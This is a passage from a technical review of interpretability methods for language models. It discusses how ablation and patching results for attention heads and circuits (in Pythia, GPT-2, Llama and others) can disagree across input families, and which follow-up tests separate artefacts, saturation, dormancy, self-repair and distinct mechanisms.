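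A researcher could make the comparison properly by putting all ten heads through the seven steps on both the word lists and the random blocks, using the same replacement method and measure throughout. If Wang's five heads had large effects on random blocks but small effects on word lists, even when all five were removed together, the input family would be the likely reason for the disagreement. Testing lists in Huang's format without the repetition would show whether the early heads do anything specific to copying.

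### From symbols to natural-language reports

Li and colleagues designed their 2026 study to test whether heads that respond to the balance of two symbols also help a model weigh evidence written in English.

The symbolic prompts contain a total of 200 Bs and Cs in varying proportions, followed by 50 As and a fixed cue for an answer. One test compares a prompt containing 50 Bs and 150 Cs with one containing 150 Bs and 50 Cs. It measures how far the change in counts moves the model's preference between two answer words, such as "yes" and "no", neither of which is correct.

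The English prompts do have correct answers. Each contains 16 reports about an item in one of two states, and the model has to say whether more reports support one state than the other. "The item is open" and "the item is not closed" both count as support for open. Li and colleagues used each state word eight times and made eight of the reports negative, so counting the word "open" doesn't help. They also asked every question in both directions, so a model that always answered "yes" would be right only half the time.

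Researchers chose eight attention heads in Pythia-410M using only symbolic prompts with yes/no answers, then zeroed those heads' outputs at the last position of the English test prompts. For comparison, they chose another eight heads using English prompts with different wording and different pairs of states from the test prompts. With no heads zeroed, the model answered 77.2% of the test questions correctly.

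| Heads removed | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Share of the count effect removed |
|---|---|---|
| Eight chosen on symbolic prompts | 8.2 | 43% |
| Eight chosen on English prompts | 15.2 | 73% |
| Eight random heads from the same layers | 0.8 | 6% |

Disabling the heads chosen on symbols lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, about ten times as much as disabling the controls, so the symbolic test found heads that matter in English. But disabling the heads chosen on English lowered accuracy about twice as much, so the symbolic test also missed some of the most important heads. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the intact model scores 27.2 points above that. Disabling the symbolic heads removed about 30% of this advantage.

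Li and colleagues summarise the comparison with a transfer ratio. If T is the score of the transferred heads, N the score of heads chosen on the new family and R the score of random heads, the ratio is

$$\text{transfer ratio} = \frac{T - R}{N - R}$$

The score averages how much of the count effect disappears when the heads are removed and how much returns when they are patched. The resulting ratio is 0.555, where 1 would mean that heads chosen on symbols matter as much as heads chosen on English, and 0 would mean that they matter no more than random heads. The ratio compares the sizes of effects, so 0.555 doesn't mean that the two sets share 55% of their heads.

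In a larger version with more topics and paraphrases, removing heads chosen on symbolic prompts lowered accuracy by 7.4 points in Pythia-410M, 8.6 in Pythia-1B and 4.9 in GPT-2. The mean transfer ratios were 0.520, 0.557 and 0.438. Li and colleagues calculated a ratio only where the count effect and the English heads' advantage over random heads were both large enough to divide by. GPT-2 met this condition in nine of 12 cases, so its mean ratio excludes the three weakest. Neither version has confidence intervals for these summaries, and the larger one used only one random seed to select heads.

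The main uncertainty is what the heads contribute in both families. They might weigh the evidence, or they might only help the model express a decision as "yes" or "no", since both kinds of prompt required those words. The symbolic experiments give some reason to suspect the second explanation. Heads chosen with the answers "various" and "successful" removed 77% of the count effect when the answers were "yes" and "no", but only 38% when they were "cat" and "dog". Adding yes/no questions that require no weighing of reports would help separate the two explanations. If the eight heads mattered as much on those questions, their role would be to produce the answer.

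Transfer could also fail within the symbolic family. Li and colleagues chose eight heads on one ordering of the symbols and patched them on another, scoring full recovery of the count effect as 1 and no improvement as 0. Scores ranged from 0.89 down to −0.84, where a negative score means that patching moved the output away from its target. Rewording the cue for the answer reduced transfer much less, with scores between 0.70 and 0.96. Some pairs of orderings differ more than symbols and English do, which a single figure for "transfer from symbolic prompts" would hide.

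### Moving a head's output into another prompt

A head can matter on two kinds of input for different reasons. Ablation shows only that the head matters on both, so showing that it performs the same computation requires another kind of test. Quirke tried copying heads' outputs from one prompt into another in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

Quirke first selected heads by comparing the effects of removing them across families of prompts. The families covered arithmetic, comparison, properties of digits, dates and clock times, with factual questions as a control. A head's selectivity was the damage from removing it in one family minus the largest damage in any other. This is stricter than subtracting the average, because a head that matters in just one other family loses most of its score. Of the 18 combinations of model and family, 13 had a set of five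 heads that was clearly selective, two had sets whose removal also did broader damage, and three had no selective set.

The selected heads passed two further tests. Quirke could usually identify the type of problem from their outputs using a simple classifier, which was 76% to 93% accurate for the five heads together. After ablating a head, restoring its original output in the same prompt often repaired the damage. For L0H0 in Qwen on clock-time problems, restoring the output at the prompt positions repaired 82% of the damage, compared with 6% at the answer positions.

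The cross-prompt test makes a stronger demand. If a head's output carries the instruction to add, copying it from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add. Quirke used three controls:

- The source prompt requires the same computation as the target, which shows how much any similar prompt would change the scores.
- The source prompt has the same answer but requires a different computation, which shows whether the patch moves an answer instead of an operation.
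- The target receives its own original output, which should change nothing if the patching works properly.

Quirke ran the full test in roughly eight of the 15 combinations of model and computation family and found no clean transfer. Some patches had almost no effect. Copying the output of Llama head L0H5 for digit problems changed the log-probability of the source answer by only 0.001 nats, although restoring the same head in its own prompt had repaired all the damage. Other patches, including the clock-time patch described earlier, changed the scores no more than their controls did.

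A negative result means little if the method could not have given a positive one, so Quirke tested the method on two cases where something transferable was known to exist. One was a function vector, an average direction computed from worked examples that represents a task. Adding it to Qwen's activations raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80% on prompts that did not specify the task. On prompts that explicitly asked for the opposite task, the success rate stayed at zero.

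In the other case, Quirke trained a small transformer three times to add and subtract single digits, keeping only the last digit of the result. One of the three models developed a compact internal state that determined whether it added or subtracted. Moving that state made the model switch operations in 94% of cases, compared with 4% before the intervention and 33% for the strongest control. The other two did not develop such a state, so they could not be used to test whether the method would find one.

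These controls show only that the method can supply a missing instruction in Qwen and override an instruction in one very small model. Both interventions changed the residual stream, not the output of a selected head. The main experiment looked for heads whose output overrides an explicit instruction in a 7-billion-parameter model, and neither control shows that the method could detect such a head. Quirke therefore does not claim that such heads are absent. The claim that the tested heads carry a reusable operation lacks support, and the operation may instead be spread over several heads or carried by other components.

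Quirke extended the test to problems in which Qwen had to add or subtract and then multiply. The intervention added a direction in the residual stream that separated addition from subtraction. It never produced the other operation's answer, in 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 32 to do the reverse. The 95% upper limit on the true rate is 10.9% for each switch, well below the 30% that Quirke had set in advance as the smallest effect of interest. This rules out a large effect for this direction at this layer, though one of the two interventions is weaker evidence because it barely changed the output.

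## Deciding what a disagreement between inputs means

Suppose ablating a head raises a model's loss by 1.2 nats on repeated random tokens but barely changes it on prose. The head may do nothing in prose, or the rest of the model may compensate for its removal. The metric may also miss an effect on prose, or one of the two results may be an artefact. Each explanation calls for a different follow-up test. It makes sense to start with tests of the measurement, because they are easy to run and may remove the disagreement.

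### Artefacts and saturated measures

An artefact often comes from a feature that only one input family has. Balogh's capacity curve for L3H0, for example, disappeared once he fixed input length. Researchers can check for an artefact by ablating the head on matched inputs without the trigger, ablating control heads on the same inputs, and trying a second replacement activation. If the damage is just as large without the trigger, the original result is not evidence for the claimed function.

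A measure is saturated when it is so close to its limit that it can barely change. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and removing a head lowers the logit difference by 2 in both prose and repeated blocks. In prose, the correct answer starts with a lead of 1, so its probability falls from 73% to 27% and the model's top answer changes. In a repeated block, the correct answer starts with a lead of 8, so its probability falls only from 99.97% to 99.75%. Accuracy stays the same, and the log-probability falls by 0.002 nats, compared with 1 nat in prose.

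The head does the same thing in both families, but only the logit difference shows this. Researchers should therefore report the intact and ablated scores for every family, not just the change. They can also compare inputs on which the correct answer has a similar lead before ablation.

### Heads that are dormant on some inputs

If the disagreement remains after these checks, the next step is to examine what the head writes in the family where removing it has little effect. Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, call a head active when it adds a lot to the residual stream and dormant when it adds very little. A dormant head puts most of its attention on an attention sink whose value vector is very small, so the head's output is close to zero.

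Guo and colleagues first produced this behaviour in a one-layer transformer with a single head. In its artificial training text, most characters depended only on the character before them. But the character after a trigger (a "t", an "e" or a space) was a copy of the character before the trigger. The trained head attended to the preceding character at triggers and to the start-of-text marker elsewhere. When the researchers zeroed the attention layer, the model predicted the copied characters worse than a random guess would but predicted the others as well as before.

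They then found a similar contrast in Llama 2-7B, where head L16H25 attended mainly to a sink in Wikipedia passages but not in code from GitHub. Setting its value vectors to zero clearly raised the loss on code but barely changed it on Wikipedia. Zero is a fairly natural replacement on Wikipedia because the head's output there is already small. A mean over code would be a worse choice because it could add a signal normally absent from prose.

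The result supports the claim that Llama 2-7B uses L16H25 on GitHub code and hardly uses it on Wikipedia. It does not identify what activates the head, because code and encyclopaedia articles differ in indentation, punctuation, vocabulary and repetition. Guo and colleagues chose this head because its behaviour was easy to interpret, and they note that other heads may become active under subtler conditions. A researcher could test whether layout matters by removing the indentation from code, or by laying out prose like code, and then measuring the head's attention to the sink and the effect of ablating the head.

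### Damage that the rest of the model repairs

A head can also write a lot in prose and still seem unimportant, because later parts of the model compensate when it is gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure this by comparing the change in the correct token's logit with the change in the head's direct effect (DE), which is the head's own contribution to that logit:

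$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablation removes all of it, the change in direct effect is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Earlier studies had found self-repair on narrow sets of prompts, such as IOI sentences, or after removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda looked for it on ordinary text. They ablated single heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models by replacing each head's output with its output on unrelated text. In Pythia-1B, they tested this on a million tokens from the Pile. The models partly compensated for many heads in later layers, but the logit usually still fell.

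Self-repair varied greatly from token to token. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect on a token poorly predicted how much ablating the head would change the token's logit. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the ablation raised the correct token's logit. A researcher therefore cannot measure self-repair on one template and use that measurement to correct an ablation result on other text.

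Layer normalisation can also compensate for a removed head, even without backup heads. Before turning the residual stream into logits, the model divides it by a number that grows with the stream's overall size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains, including other contributions to the correct token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, though they treat the figure as a rough guide.

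The replacement activation affects this kind of repair. Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which L11H2 in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens with resampling, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest avoiding zero ablation or holding the divisor at its original value.

Some repair also comes from neurons that normally counteract the head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head removes both contributions, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Different neurons counteract the head on different prompts. For L10H11 in Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten largest sources of repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

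To tell a dormant head from one whose loss the model compensates for, a researcher can measure the head's direct effect and ablation effect in both input families. In the family where ablation does little, a dormant head has a small direct effect, while a head with a large direct effect is probably being compensated for. If so, the damage should appear when the researcher ablates the head while holding later components at their original activations, or ablates suspected backup heads at the same time.

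This comparison works only for heads that affect the logits directly. L4H11 in GPT-2 small, which passes information to the induction heads, could have almost no direct effect and still matter. For a head like this, the researcher has to trace its effect on the later heads or remove the whole group.

Rushing and Nanda find it somewhat reassuring that self-repair is incomplete. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so their effects will often be large enough to notice even when greatly reduced. Findings about borderline heads are less reliable, because a difference in self-repair could put the same head above the threshold in one family of inputs and below it in another.

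### One function behind several descriptions

For L10H7 in GPT-2 small, a broader description resolved the disagreement between inputs. In 2022, Wang and colleagues called it a "negative name mover" because it attends to "Mary" in IOI prompts and lowers the logit of that name. This was accurate, but the prompts left open whether the token had to be a name, or whether it had to be the correct answer. In later prompts about the iPhone, the head lowered the logit of "Google", which is neither a person's name nor the true answer. Judged by its effect on the correct answer, the head seemed harmful in the IOI prompts and helpful in the iPhone prompts.

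Callum McDougall and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied L10H7 on open web text and proposed a function that covers both cases. When earlier layers predict a token that has appeared in the text, the head attends to that earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary" in IOI prompts, and other heads raise the logit of "Google" in the iPhone prompts. Suppressing the copied token improves the prediction if that token is wrong and worsens it otherwise.

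Copy suppression also explains some of the self-repair in IOI. If a researcher removes the name movers, the earlier layers favour "Mary" less strongly, so the suppressing heads lower its logit less. This restores some of the lost logit without any other head promoting the name.

A broad description can be too easy to fit to known results, so it should also predict new ones. Copy suppression predicts that L10H7 will lower a copied answer even when the answer is true, as Campregher and colleagues later found with prompts about Apple. A more direct test would separate the two parts of the trigger, using one set of prompts that contain a token the earlier layers do not predict and another set that lead those layers to predict a token absent from the text. If the description is right, L10H7 should do little in either set but suppress a token that is both present in the text and predicted by the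 earlier layers.

### Several functions in one head

Other heads fit a single description less well. Gould and colleagues first defined successor heads using isolated tokens such as weekdays, months, numbers and letters. A head qualified if, for more than half of these tokens, its weights favoured the next item over every other item in the same sequence. L12H0 had the highest score in Pythia-1.4B. If Gould and colleagues had tested only these sequences, they would have had no reason to think that L12H0 did anything else.

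They then examined L12H0 on 128 passages from the Pile, each 512 tokens long. They looked at the positions where the head lowered the loss and used rules based on its attention and the correct next token to sort them into four kinds of behaviour:

- Succession: the head attends to an item in a sequence and the next token is its successor, such as "15" after "14- and".
- Acronyms: the next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the word that the head attends to most. In one example, the text was "Generalized Single Step Single Solve (" and the next token was "GS".
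- Copying: the head attends to an earlier occurrence of the next token.
- Greater-than: the next token comes later in a sequence than an item the head attends to, without being its successor, such as "third" when the head attends to "first".

Succession was the largest category by total reduction in loss. With mean ablation, about a third of the reduction came from acronyms, copying and greater-than behaviour together, and 28.7% did not fit any of the four rules. A test on text full of abbreviations could therefore give a very different impression of L12H0 from a test on numbered lists.

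Two of the four categories, succession and greater-than behaviour, may come from the same mechanism, because Gould and colleagues found that the head's weights favour later items in a sequence over earlier ones in general. Acronyms are harder to explain this way, because completing one does not require moving forward in a sequence.

To establish that a head has several functions, a researcher should first measure its effect separately for each trigger, using matched inputs and control heads, and then try to disable one function without affecting the others. Gould and colleagues found directions in the head's input that represent the last digit of a number. Removing these directions and finding that succession got worse but acronyms did not would be good evidence that the head handles the two differently. If both got worse, they might share a mechanism, or the intervention might have been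 too broad.

### When different circuits do the same computation

Disagreements also arise between whole circuits. A circuit search may find different connections for two input families even if the model processes both in the same way. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call this mismatch "phantom specialization". They kept a copying task the same and varied how common its words were.

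Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again. The model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt came from one of four bands, based on how often they occur in the Pile. To control for other differences, the researchers used only whole lowercase words and matched the bands by word length, which left 703 words in each. A fifth condition drew from all four bands in proportion to how common the words were.

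They searched for circuits in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They ran the search on three separate sets of prompts for each model and condition, which gave 75 circuits. The search replaced each connection's activation with its activation on a corrupted prompt, and removed the connection if the output changed by less than a fixed amount.

Circuits for different word-frequency bands differed only slightly more than circuits from repeated searches within one band. The circuits seemed to be specialised by word frequency, especially in larger models, because an average of 74% of a circuit's connections appeared in the circuits for all five conditions in Pythia-70M, but only 27% did in Pythia-1.4B. However, two circuits from the same band in Pythia-1.4B had a mean Jaccard index of only 0.385, compared with 0.366 for two from different bands. Across the five models,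 this gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. It was reliably above zero, but only about 0.5 to 1.6 times the standard deviation between repeated searches.

Similar performance across bands is better evidence of a shared computation than similar lists of connections. On average, circuits in each model were only two or three percentage points more accurate on their own condition than on the others. Connections found in all five conditions reproduced only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers also built a larger core from connections found in at least three conditions. In every model above 70M parameters, this core closed at least 99% of the gap between the stricter core and the full circuit, leaving very little for connections specific to one band to contribute.

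Bayat Makou and colleagues also added each band's connections to the strict core and measured the gain in accuracy, which they summarised as

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{mean gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the band's own prompts}}$$

A ratio of 100% would mean the connections helped the other conditions as much as their own, and a ratio near 0% would mean they were specialised. The ratio ranged from 81% in Pythia-70M to 97% in Pythia-1.4B. In Pythia-1.4B, the mean gain was 75.6 percentage points on the same band and 73.3 on the others.

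The added connections in this measure seem to include some shared by two, three or four conditions, although the paper describes them as appearing in only one. In every model, the same-band gain equals the entire gap between the strict core and the full circuit, yet the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition contribute almost nothing to closing this gap. Shared connections would naturally help more than one band. The results for the full circuits and the larger shared core do not have this problem, so they are more convincing.

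Accuracy also depended on the direction of transfer, which the averages don't show. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on more common words, while circuits found with more common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the other circuits' connections. That explanation is compatible with a single mechanism, but a circuit from one band was still not always an adequate substitute for a circuit from another.

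The researchers also ran a test on the full models that didn't rely on circuits. They took the residual stream at the last position of one prompt and inserted it into a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and swaps within a band gave almost the same result. In most of the models, the swap worked best in one of the last few layers, where the model may already have found the answer. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the models represent the answer the same way across bands than that they find it the same way.

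### Why scoring whole components hid the pattern

Many studies test a circuit by keeping everything its components write, even if the search selected only some of their outgoing connections. Suppose one circuit includes the connection from head A to head B, while another includes the connection from head A to head C. Testing whole components keeps both connections in both tests. The two circuits then behave more alike than they would if only the selected connections were kept, and a circuit that lacks an important connection may appear complete.

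Bayat Makou and colleagues compared this method with a stricter one that keeps only the selected connections. Whole-component scoring raised the strict core's accuracy above the stricter method's result by 22 percentage points in Pythia-70M and by 85 points in Pythia-1.4B. Scores that high left little sign that the core was incomplete or that adding the connections shared by most bands could complete it.

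Ablating a head is similarly coarse, because it removes all the head's outgoing connections at once. In Pythia-1B, every head the researchers classified as an induction head was part of the strict core. Comparing the important heads could therefore show close agreement between bands even where comparing connections suggested specialisation. Before interpreting such a difference, researchers should check whether both studies used the same unit.

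### What the tests could have missed

A finding of no specialisation is informative only if the method can detect specialisation when it exists. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the model should copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query or ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

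Seven models learned both rules. In six, removing attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, while removing layers of neurons did the reverse. The researchers then ran their usual circuit search on those six models. The mean Jaccard index was 0.789 between circuits for the same rule and 0.211 between circuits for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was about −6%, so the connections for one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect two clearly separate mechanisms, but this does not show that it would detect partly overlapping ones in a large pretrained model.

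The study could also miss small differences in the copying task. The researchers calculate that they had an 80% chance of detecting a same-band advantage only if it was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. They found an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models, but it vanished with zero ablation, so they suggest that resampling had created it.

The evidence for that explanation is mixed. In Pythia-160M, accuracy under zero ablation was high enough to measure a difference, and the gains were equal at 12.7 points. In the three largest models, zero ablation brought accuracy close to zero, and adding connections raised it by less than half a point in any condition, so an advantage of two points could not have appeared. The same-band advantage in those models was larger with mean ablation than with resampling (in Pythia-410M, 6.8 points compared with 1.6), but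 it was not statistically significant. A small specialised contribution therefore remains possible.

The circuits also do not distinguish between token positions. If two bands use the same connection at different positions, the method counts it as shared. It would also not detect differences between the signals that a component carries.

### Do different templates use different mechanisms?

Low overlap between circuits does not by itself establish that their mechanisms differ. In the copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues found low overlap even when they repeated a search on the same band. Wu and colleagues found groups of subject-verb agreement templates in GPT-2 small whose circuits shared almost no connections, but this alone does not show that the groups use different mechanisms.

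However, the patterns of overlap differ. In the copying study, circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much as circuits from the same band. In Wu and colleagues' study, circuits overlapped substantially within a group of templates and hardly at all between groups. This second pattern is closer to that of the two-rule control, but the Jaccard indices are not directly comparable because the studies built their circuits differently.

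Unlike changing word frequency, changing a template may also alter the structure of the task. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement and again found broad transfer, but all their prompts put another noun between the subject and the verb. Wu and colleagues' templates differ in whether the subject comes right before the verb, so a result about word frequency cannot rule out that the model uses different mechanisms for different templates.

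Wu and colleagues have some evidence beyond overlap, since a circuit found on one prompt favoured the wrong verb on another. This could mean that the mechanisms differ, or that the circuit was incomplete. Their search scored connections using gradients, and searches of this kind may well produce incomplete circuits. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried one, its circuits had 2% to 15% accuracy in the four larger models, while circuits of the same size from their main method had 88% to 96%.

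To settle the question, a researcher could search several times within each group of templates and keep the connections that recur. They could then test each group's circuit on new prompts from both groups. If a shared core worked for both, the low overlap would be misleading. If each circuit worked well only on its own group and adding the other group's connections did not help, the case for different mechanisms would be much stronger.

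Even high overlap between circuits would leave some uncertainty, because a shared head can carry different internal signals in different templates. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026) that found this in an IOI head whose general role stayed the same. Checking for this requires moving the head's output between templates as well as comparing the circuits.

### Predicting behaviour on new inputs

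A good explanation of a disagreement should predict what will happen on untested inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined whether attention patterns can help with this, using hundreds of transformers trained independently on one synthetic classification task. On inputs unlike their training data, the models followed several rules. Models whose attention was hierarchical on familiar inputs were likely to follow a hierarchical rule on the new ones.

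This was true even when ablation suggested that the models did not rely on those attention patterns to apply the rule. An attention pattern can therefore help predict behaviour without causing it, perhaps because the same training conditions favour both. A researcher could use attention to choose which input family to test next, but would still need an intervention to find out whether the head matters there. The study also compared hundreds of models trained on one task, which is rarely possible with large pretrained models.

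### Choosing the follow-up test

More than one explanation can apply to the same disagreement. For example, a head might be dormant on Wikipedia and partly compensated for on code. The table begins with measurement problems because they can make every later test misleading.

| Explanation | What would suggest it | Follow-up test | What to claim if the test supports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artefact | The effect is just as large without the trigger or for control heads | Use matched inputs, check the code and change the replacement activation | Withdraw the claim that the trigger caused the effect |
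| Saturated measure | The intact or ablated score is close to its limit in one family | Compare logit differences on inputs with a similar starting lead | The original scores cannot establish a difference between the families |
| Function used only on some inputs | The head attends to a sink and writes little in one family | Vary one property of the input at a time until the head becomes active | The head has this function when the identified trigger is present |
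| Compensation | The direct effect is large but ablation does little damage | Hold later components fixed, or also remove the likely backups | The head contributes, but the model can partly or fully replace it |
| One broader function | The head changes different tokens in each family, but a single rule covers them all | Test each part of the proposed trigger separately and predict the result on a new family | Replace the narrow descriptions with the broader one |
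| Several functions | The head has clear effects with triggers that no single rule covers | Try to disable one function while leaving the others intact | List each function with its own trigger |
| Different circuits for the same computation | Overlap is low between families, but also low between repeated searches in one family | Test circuits across families, keeping only the selected connections, and look for a shared core | The circuits differ, but there is no evidence of separate mechanisms |
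| Different mechanisms | Overlap is much lower between families than within them, and circuits fail to transfer | Repeat the transfer test with circuits that work well on new prompts from their own family | The model handles these families differently |
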